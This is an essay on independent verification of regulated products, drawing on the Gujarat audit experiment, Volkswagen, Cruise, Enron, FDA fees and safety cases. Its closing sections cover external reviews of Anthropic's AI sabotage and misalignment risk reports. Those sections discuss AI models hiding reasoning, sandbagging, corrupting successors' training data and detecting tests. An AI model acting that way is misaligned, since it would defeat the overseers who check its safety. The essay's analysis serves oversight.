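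Notified bodies had to requalify under these rules, and many devices needed new certificates, which created long queues. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for existing devices to 2027 and 2028 because it feared shortages.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

A more independent tester using the same test would have made little difference in Volkswagen's case. In the United States, carmakers run most of the emissions tests needed for approval, and the EPA repeats some of them. Carmakers and the EPA both run the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected this test from information such as the position of the steering wheel and the length of the drive. It turned the emissions controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road.

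*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), by Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University, showed that two Volkswagens that passed the laboratory test exceeded the legal limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. The team put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads, taking one Volkswagen from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group that commissioned the work, had not suspected fraud and had hoped to show that American diesels were clean.

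The measurements did not show why the cars polluted more on the road. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested them again and found they still exceeded the limit. The company admitted the cheating in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next diesel models. The EPA put the emissions at up to 40 times the limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

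The EPA then told manufacturers that it would also test cars in ways they could not predict. From September 2017 the EU required new models to pass a test on the road, although at first they could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. Since 2020 EU governments have also had to test cars already on sale, at least one for every 40,000 new vehicles registered the year before. Manufacturers can therefore no longer rely on cars that keep emissions low only in the laboratory. Some AI models can also detect when someone is testing them.

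### Driverless cars

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise staff showed regulators a video at a meeting the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency.

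A law firm that investigated for Cruise concluded that the company had tried to show the full video but had connection problems. Staff who knew about the dragging had decided to rely on the video to show it and did not mention it themselves. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to the federal road safety regulator.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise paid a $1.5 million civil penalty over its incomplete reports and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had filed a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service that December. The car's cameras had recorded what happened, so a rule that sent the complete recording straight to the regulator would have prevented Cruise's staff from choosing what to disclose.

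Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, publishes comparisons between its cars and human drivers. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the latest covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and finds 82% fewer crashes with injuries. Federal rules require companies to report many crashes, and the government publishes the reports, so outsiders can check them against Waymo's own list. California also collects mileage figures, but elsewhere outsiders mostly have to rely on Waymo's count.

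The human baseline requires more judgement, because people don't report every minor crash and Waymo's cars drive only on certain roads. In an invented example, human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and driverless cars have 0.72, which is 82% fewer. If the correct human figure for those roads were 2, the reduction would still be 64%, so an error in the baseline would have to be very large to reverse the result. Insurance claims are another check. A 2024 study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer injury claims over about 25 million miles, although Waymo's staff helped write it.

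Deaths are too rare for a confident comparison. American drivers have about 1.2 fatal injuries per 100 million miles, or slightly more than three per 270 million. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have about a one in six chance of one death or none over that distance.

An injury rate can also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. In 2025 cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars illegally passing buses that had stopped for children. The cameras belonged to the school district, so Waymo did not control the evidence. Waymo changed its software, but the district recorded further violations, and the company issued a recall that December.

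On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reports that several had entered a section closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued its service on city streets. The restriction is consistent with Waymo's good average safety record, because a car can be safer than human drivers on most trips and still handle a closed freeway badly.

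This case also shows why it helps if a regulator can withdraw part of an approval. If California could only have banned the whole service or done nothing, it might have waited for an injury before acting, and a full ban could have put people back in cars with more dangerous drivers. But a condition on approval only helps if someone detects violations. Here the cars drove up to the police, which a regulator can't count on.

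### What separates success from failure

The best defence of delegation is the safety of commercial flying. Between 2010 and 2018, US airlines had one passenger death in roughly 90 million flights. A system in which manufacturers approve most of their own certification work can't be generally broken if it produces aircraft this safe. But this record leaves out both MAX crashes, which happened to foreign airlines. It also reflects good pilots, maintenance and air traffic control, and many of the aircraft were older designs. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought the record had made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

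Aviation is good at learning from failure. Government investigators examine airliner crashes, and airlines and repair stations must report serious malfunctions even when nobody is hurt. Elias explains that the FAA looks for patterns in these reports and can order every operator to inspect or replace a part. If a company's engineer wrongly approves a familiar kind of pump, the fault will probably show up in the reports, and the FAA can correct it. Decades of such corrections have made the standard tests for pumps reliable, so it matters less who runs them.

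MCAS had no such history, but Boeing's description made it look like part of a system that did. PIP changed its gel after gaining approval, and Volkswagen's cars behaved differently outside the laboratory. Each company passed a check that relied on the product matching its paperwork. A regulator that delegates therefore needs its own way to find out what is new or different, such as checking purchase invoices, measuring emissions on the road, or requiring company engineers to report their doubts directly to it.

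Random re-checks can help with the rest. Suppose a manufacturer's staff approve 1,000 items, 20 of them wrongly, and the regulator repeats 5% of the checks at random. It has about a 64% chance of finding at least one of the errors, which would be a reason to look harder at the other items. But if the only error is in one new flight-control system, the chance of finding it is 5%. The regulator should always examine such a system itself, even if this takes years, and keep random re-checks for parts with a long record.

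## Does it matter who chooses and pays the verifier?

The best evidence on whether verifiers go easy on the companies that choose and pay them comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Researchers changed how pollution auditors were chosen, paid and checked, and false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Studies of credit ratings, car inspections and factory audits mostly also find that how verifiers are chosen and paid matters, but their designs are weaker.

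### How Gujarat audited its factories

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. As 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) recounts, the state's High Court responded by requiring polluting factories to have outside audits, on top of inspections by the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

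Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. An audit team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent its report to the factory and the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the safeguards the system had on paper. An audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, every team had to requalify every two years, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report.

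Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking all the measurements at a textile factory, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. As a result, many auditors probably skipped some measurements. The regulator assumed that the reports were inaccurate, and its review of them was little more than a formality.

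### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory, which had to accept the one assigned. The auditor's fee came from a central pool raised for the study and was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then rechecked a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.

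In the second year, the researchers added a bonus for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with a second team's measurements under both systems.

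### What the back-checks found

The clearest results concern particulate matter (soot and dust) from boiler chimneys. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit, but only 41% of back-check readings were. Auditors put 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of back-check readings fell in that range.

The back-checks didn't cluster just below the limit, as they would have if factories were cleaning up only as much as the law requires. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to put it just below the limit, because the factory then passes without looking suspiciously clean. The back-checks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, so some auditors apparently didn't measure even when the result would have pleased their client.

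The pattern held across all the air and water pollutants together. The percentages below are calculated from the estimates of Duflo and colleagues:

| Share of readings | Old system: auditors | Old system: back-checks | New system: auditors | New system: back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |

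The gap between the compliance rates in auditors' reports and in back-checks shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some false reporting continued under the new system, since auditors still reported about twice as many readings just below the limit as the back-checks did.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when the factory was under the new system, which suggests that the difference between the systems did not arise simply because more honest firms signed up for the new one.

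### How far pollution fell

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) One common measure of water pollution averaged 191 milligrams per litre at factories whose waste water got no further treatment, with a standard deviation of 203. The legal limit was 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, a large drop that would still leave the average factory far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

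The size of the fall depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate dropped to 0.14 or 0.11, depending on the cap. They preferred the uncapped estimate because those factories had a history of violations and other samples from them were also dirty. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, reports a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants", which could lead readers to think both improved.

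The dirtiest factories cut their pollution most, probably because the regulator was most likely to punish them. When inspectors found a factory polluting at up to 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases. When they found one polluting at more than ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. An accurate audit gave a factory a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on it.

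A parallel test supports this. Duflo and colleagues also had retired officials inspect some factories more often, raising inspections from about two a year to four. In preliminary results, the regulator cited these factories for more violations, but their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers thought the extra inspections had little effect because any penalty was still several steps away.

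### What the experiment cannot separate

The researchers changed the choice of auditor, the source and size of the fee, and the back-checks at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each change mattered. They had too few factories to test each one separately.

When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, the pollution readings that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to those under the old system. This suggests that the bonus helped, although something else could have changed at the same time. Back-checks may also have helped on their own, because auditors became more accurate at old-system factories after a recent back-check of their work.

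Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little. The researchers estimated that a proper audit cost the auditor about 26,000 rupees more than an audit under the old system, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. An auditor who expected no checks could have taken the extra money and kept inventing numbers. Back-checks alone might also have achieved little, since a factory free to choose its auditor would still have preferred a lenient one. Random assignment at the old fee would have left auditors without enough money to take the measurements. These arguments are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

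It also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the back-checkers might have started to collude with the auditors, as the researchers acknowledge.

### What Gujarat did next

The regulator's leaders approved the changes in 2012, but the court that had created the audit system also had to agree. Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so officials can't steer a factory towards a friendly auditor. Factories pay the auditors again, but because the fee is fixed, they can't use it to reward a favourable report.

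The back-checks were less fully implemented. According to J-PAL, the new guidelines required someone to double-check the auditors' work, but 3ie found that as of 2019 officials were still only reading the reports and nobody was repeating the measurements on site. One former official said the regulator had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suggests a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the delay. Gujarat therefore adopted a version that the experiment had not tested, without the repeat measurements that would show whether it works. The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar systems but did not adopt them.

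India's national government has since gone further, at least in its written rules. The Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025, require random assignment of auditors to projects and bar auditors from checking a project if they wrote its environmental impact assessment. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and they still list audits assigned by the project's own developer among auditors' duties. It isn't clear how that fits with random assignment. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a critique on the Indian legal blog Law and Other Things, warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

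### When bond issuers began to pay for ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They once sold their ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment models.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. The higher ratings lowered the interest rate on a bond by about a tenth of a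 percentage point, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year.

S&P's decision to switch wasn't random, but the comparison with Moody's rules out a general improvement in bonds as the explanation. Jiang and colleagues also found that S&P raised its ratings only where it had more reason to please the issuer, such as on bonds likely to bring in higher fees. The study can't show that the new ratings were less accurate, because S&P might have been too harsh before.

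*Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), from the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends the issuer-pays model. It argues that ratings paid for by investors or sponsored by governments would be no better, and points out that even in the troubled mortgage markets of 2008 and 2009, bonds with higher ratings defaulted less often. But an agency can rank bonds correctly and still rate all of them too generously. If it rated every bond one category too high, higher-rated bonds would still default less often, but an investor who bought only bonds above a certain grade would be taking more risk than intended.

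An issuer can also ask several agencies for an opinion and hire the most favourable. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement under which the agencies would charge up front for their ratings. That weakens the link between the fee and the result, but the issuer still chooses the agency.

### When car inspectors compete

In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions, and the driver chooses the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other testing stations. Each additional station within a fifth of a mile raised the pass rate by just under 0.1 percentage points. Only about 7% of cars failed, so each one meant that roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The pass rate kept rising up to about the sixth competitor.

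The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete by charging less. They could instead offer an easy pass and hope that a grateful driver would come back for repairs. New stations, which had few regular customers, responded to nearby competitors about four times as strongly as established stations did.

Bennett and colleagues did not repeat the tests, so they could not identify which passes were false. Stations in areas with many stations might also have had cleaner cars, though the study allowed for a car's model, age and mileage. Some stations test only one organisation's own vehicles, such as a police department's, and so had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise when there were more stations nearby, which is the best evidence against an innocent explanation. Competition also made little difference for cars from 2001 onwards, for which the federal rules made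 cheating harder.

*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) finds that false reports appeared in Chile as soon as car inspection stations began to compete. When a single company did all the inspections in a market, approval rates and emissions fell permanently, and service did not get worse. Companies could still compete beforehand for the right to run the inspections. A driver whose area has only one inspection company can't take the car to a more lenient one. Taking away the customer's choice may therefore help even when the customer still pays.

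### When factories pay for their own audits

In 2012 a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits and barred windows. Auditors had certified its working conditions weeks earlier. Large brands rely on such audits to find out whether their suppliers use child labour, underpay workers or block fire exits. Either the brand or the supplier may pay for the audit.

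Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009, all by one auditing company. Auditors reported about 8% fewer violations per audit (5.9 instead of 6.5) when the supplier or its agent paid. The study compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories can't explain this. The brand nearly always decided who would pay, so it is less likely that suppliers with something to hide volunteered to pay. But payers weren't assigned at random, and without back-checks the study could not show how many violations the auditors missed.

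The auditors' history with the factory, gender and training mattered about as much as who paid them. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, and all-female teams reported about 6% more than all-male ones. Auditors with more training also found more. By the study's estimates, four or five extra courses for a team's best-trained member would add about as many violations to the report as having the brand pay.

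### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The American energy company Enron used partnerships run by its finance chief to hide debts and losses. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work.

Andersen's senior partners knew that Enron was a risky client. In February 2001 they discussed whether to keep it, and decided to do so. According to a note of the meeting, the fees could reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, an internal expert at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. In March, after Enron complained about him, Andersen removed him from his role in overseeing the work. In November, Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million,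 and in December it went bankrupt.

Concern for its reputation may not stop a large auditor from helping a client cheat, because the partner handling the client can have different incentives from the firm. Enron provided well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so the firm had far more to lose than to gain. But Enron was the main client of the partner in charge in Houston, and losing it would have damaged his career. Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and almost all its staff.

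The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, bans auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. A committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, must hire the auditor and set its fee, and the partner in charge must hand over to another after five years. The company still pays, and it can keep the same audit firm indefinitely. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, had supported making companies change firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt this. The European Union later began requiring listed companies to change auditors or invite new bids, normally after ten years.

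The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors. Listed companies provide most of its funding through a levy based on their size, so an auditor can't reduce the board's income by complaining about a bad inspection. Inspectors review part of the work on selected audits. This is similar to a back-check, except that inspectors usually examine the auditor's files instead of repeating any measurements.

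In 2024 the board found that in 39% of the audits it reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46% in 2023. The rate at the four largest firms was 20%. These figures probably overstate how common the problem is across all audits, because the board deliberately picks many of the riskier ones. Too little evidence also doesn't mean that a company's accounts are wrong. Still, such lapses are common more than 20 years after the reforms.

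Some evidence suggests that inspections help. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors of US-listed companies whose governments let the board inspect them with those whose governments did not. Auditors that the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Companies chose and paid their auditors in both groups, so the prospect of inspection seems to matter even when the auditee pays.

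Inspections work less well if auditors know what will be inspected. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at the audit firm KPMG obtained the board's secret lists of audits it planned to inspect, and the firm reworked some of its files before the inspectors arrived. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. The Gujarat researchers made back-checks random and unannounced to avoid this problem, but someone still had to keep the list secret.

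### Drug companies and the FDA's fees

Drug companies pay a large part of the cost of reviewing their own products. In the 2026 financial year, a company owed the FDA about $4.7 million for a new drug application that included clinical data. Companies also pay yearly fees for drugs they already sell. The industry does pay its own regulator, as critics sometimes say, but that description leaves out important differences from an arrangement in which the audited company pays its auditor.

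The company can't choose its reviewers or take its application to a rival agency, and it owes the same fee whether the FDA approves or rejects the drug. The money goes to the agency, not to the people who make the decision. Congress also requires a minimum level of public funding before the FDA may spend the fees. In these respects, the system is closer to Gujarat's new arrangement than to its old one.

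However, the fees come with deadlines. Congress introduced the fees in 1992, when companies and patients were complaining about slow reviews, and renews them every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate how much companies will pay and how quickly the agency will work. The FDA usually aims to decide on 90% of standard applications for new kinds of drug within ten months of accepting them for review, and on urgent ones within six. It can meet a deadline by refusing a drug, but it has to finish its analysis by then either way.

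The fees did speed up reviews. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons barely changed, from 3.1% of those approved in the eight years before 1993 to 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs had saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and put the loss from drugs that proved unsafe at no more than 56,000 years.

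The evidence on last-minute decisions is more worrying. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that FDA approvals cluster just before deadlines, and that drugs approved then had more safety problems later. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, studied 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times as many later safety events, such as withdrawals and serious new warnings, after adjusting for other differences.

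This doesn't prove that deadlines cause harm. Reviewers may take longest over drugs with doubtful evidence, and those drugs would have more safety problems whatever the deadline. In the same study, drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer safety events than others, probably because they were the easy cases. A regulator that charges no user fees might also rush approvals to meet its own deadlines. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and that these drugs also have more serious side effects.

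The present agreement ends in September 2027. Talks on the next one, which will run until 2032, began with a public meeting in July 2025, and the FDA must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027. The agency must publish minutes of its meetings with industry and consult patient groups separately. Companies have no say in who reviews a particular drug, but they help decide how long the reviewer will have. Their influence over review time matters more now that the FDA has lost so many staff. Congress could keep the fees and set the deadlines without negotiating them with the industry, or let reviewers take longer on a difficult case without counting it as a missed goal.

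### Payment models compared

In most of the models in the table below, including some of the better ones, the company seeking approval pays the verifier. The models differ more in whether the company can also choose the verifier, which matters when deciding how to fund verifiers of frontier AI. For example, under the older American rule for environmental impact statements, a developer could pay a contractor that the agency had chosen.

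| Model | Who chooses the verifier? | Who pays? | Who controls access to evidence? | Who receives the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat audits, old system | Factory | Factory, at a negotiated price | Factory knows the date of each visit | Factory and regulator |
| Gujarat audits, experiment | Random draw | Central pool, at a fixed rate | Factory knows the audit dates but not the back-check dates | Factory and regulator |
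| Credit ratings, issuer pays | Bond issuer | Bond issuer | Issuer, beyond what is public | Public |
| Credit ratings, investor pays | Investors | Investors | Issuer, beyond what is public | Subscribers |
| New York car inspections | Driver | Driver, at a regulated price | Station tests the car itself | Driver and state |
| Supplier audits, brand pays | Brand | Brand | Factory, under its contract with the brand | Brand |
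| US company audits since 2002 | Independent directors | Company | Company, which must not mislead the auditor | Directors get the details, the public gets the opinion |
| Environmental statements, agency's choice | Agency | Developer | Developer supplies much of it, agency can ask for more | Agency, then the public |
| FDA drug review | FDA | Companies' fees and taxpayers | FDA can demand data and inspect clinics | Company and, for approved drugs, much of it the public |

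## How can outsiders check an AI developer's safety case?

Even a verifier whom the developer neither chose nor paid still has to find the mistakes. In Gujarat, back-checkers could return to the chimney and measure again. The claim that an AI model is very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe can't be checked that way, so a verifier has to examine the developer's argument and the evidence behind it. The non-profit METR has done this several times for Anthropic. Its reviewers found real weaknesses in the reasoning, but Anthropic supplied most of the evidence and, in the most important case, kept most of it from the public.

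### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a top claim that a particular system is safe for a particular use, to a stated degree. The developer breaks this claim into smaller sub-claims and supports the lowest of them with evidence, such as test results. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to those sub-claims, and the sub-claims to the top claim. Assumptions are what the developer takes for granted, such as that nobody will steal the model.

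Suppose a developer claims that its new model gives novices no meaningful help in making a biological weapon. This invented case has two main sub-claims:

| Part | What the developer writes | What a verifier would test |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The model gives novices no meaningful help | Do "novice" and "meaningful" have definitions that a result could contradict? |
| Sub-claim 1 | Even without safeguards, the model adds little to what novices can find online | Was the trial large enough, and did participants use the model at full strength? |
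| Sub-claim 2 | Safeguards block dangerous requests | Can skilled attackers get past them if they have enough time? |
| Argument | Either sub-claim is enough, so the case survives if one of them is false | Could a single mistake make both false? |
| Evidence | Summaries of a trial with novices and of attacks on the safeguards | Do the raw records match the summaries, and did the developer leave any tests out? |
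| Assumptions | Nobody steals the model or retrains it to remove the safeguards | How good is the company's security, and can customers retrain the model? |

The developer could define "meaningful" by requiring that the model not raise the share of novices who complete some harmless stand-in laboratory tasks by more than five percentage points. Suppose it then runs a trial in which 5 of 50 people succeed with the internet alone and 6 of 50 succeed with the model as well. The two-point difference could easily be luck, but a trial this small is also compatible with a true rise of about 14 points, nearly three times the limit. Even if 10% of each group succeeded, the developer would need about 280 people per group to rule out a rise of more than five points. A verifier would also ask how well success at the stand-in tasks predicts success at making weapons, the same problem drug regulators have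 with surrogate endpoints.

A less obvious flaw in the argument about safeguards is wrongly assuming that they fail independently. Suppose a developer has three safeguards: the model's training to refuse, a filter that reads each request, and staff who review suspicious accounts. If each fails to stop one attack in ten, and their failures are unrelated, one attack in 1,000 gets through. If every wording that gets past the model also gets past the filter, and only the staff's failures are unrelated, one in 100 gets through. A verifier therefore has to attack the safeguards together, because testing each separately would give the same results in both cases.

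A single mistake could also undermine both sub-claims. If the developer tested an early version of the model and then released a stronger one, neither the trial nor the attacks would apply to the model people are using.

### Nuclear plants, oil platforms and the Nimrod

Safety cases come from industries in which accidents are rare but very harmful. Britain began to license civil nuclear sites after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, and operators had to justify a plant's safety to government inspectors before running it.

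The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after a much deadlier accident. On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The resulting leak exploded, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, thought detailed rules about equipment had not made companies think through how a whole platform could fail. He recommended that each operator produce a safety case showing that it had identified and controlled the major hazards. Since new regulations were made in 1992, every platform in British waters has needed a safety case that the regulator accepts.

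The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot air duct. The aircraft's maker, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod, which was a good opportunity to notice this danger.

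Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". Those involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork to confirm this. BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards open and did not make this clear to the Ministry of Defence. The ministry's independent adviser, the company QinetiQ, supported BAE's work without reading its reports. QinetiQ's client was the ministry, so this failure can't be blamed on the developer choosing and paying its own checker.

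Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and may overlook evidence that it isn't. She also saw little hard evidence that safety cases make systems safer.

Defenders reply that the Nimrod shows what happens when people write a safety case badly. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method. He recommended shorter documents, written by people who know the aircraft, and proposed calling them "risk cases" so that authors would start by looking for danger. Defenders also point out that rules can't cover a hazard nobody had thought of when they were written, and that a written argument at least gives critics something to challenge. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have worked on such arguments for decades, want authors to record every doubt they can find and explain how they resolved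 it.

I find Leveson's worry and this reply compatible.

A written argument's weak points become clear only if someone competent reads it and tries to refute it, which QinetiQ failed to do.

### METR's first review of Anthropic

In October 2025 Anthropic published something close to a safety case for two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concludes that there is a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of a model acting against its developer's intentions and so contributing to a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote the report voluntarily, as practice for duties it might later take on under its own safety framework, and had METR review it.

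The case covered nine routes to disaster, such as a model hiding weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of its successors. Three general claims supported the conclusion on all nine: that Opus 4 was unreliable at complicated tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic gave the reviewers: the unredacted report, a critique by Anthropic's internal reviewers and samples of its test data. The METR reviewers also questioned staff in writing and in interviews, asking, for example, how Anthropic had checked that its monitoring was accurate and whether any employee had blown the whistle. They had Anthropic complete a checklist of assumptions the report's argument depended on, but could not publish the answers.

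METR agreed that the risk was low, but objected to several steps in the argument. For example, Anthropic had cited users' ability to trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules as a sign that the model was unreliable at complex work. METR thought this was very weak evidence, since a capable model can also be easy to trick. Anthropic had also argued that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because the company would then give it less to do. METR replied that such a model might be waiting for a better opportunity.

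The most serious disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic argued that signs of a dangerous plan would show up there. METR thought that a model might act on a bad goal with little deliberation, and so write nothing incriminating. It considered this unlikely in Opus 4, partly because of experience with earlier models.

METR's review was a better check than the Nimrod's safety case received. An early draft listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, mostly because Anthropic had fixed some of the others. METR classed none of them as critical, meaning likely to change the main conclusion.

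But Anthropic supplied the extra evidence that METR obtained for the review, and METR's own tests of Claude models were from earlier work. METR mostly had to trust that Anthropic's answers were true and complete, and it acknowledged at the time that a developer could have gamed the process.

Later reviews led to changes in the documents themselves. METR (2026) reviewed the original version of Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026, along with a revised draft that it received three weeks later. That May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found Anthropic's argument inadequate. It notes that the reviewers had also seen non-public evidence. They did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out, so a reader can't tell whether the company had a stronger case than the one it published.

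### The right conclusion for a different reason

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment (models having goals their developers did not intend) into eight claims, some with sub-claims. It claims, for instance, that models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if a model did misbehave. One sub-claim relies on experience with earlier models. That is reasonable evidence, but it resembles the argument that the Nimrod had flown safely for 30 years, and it gets weaker the more a new model differs from the old ones.

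In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

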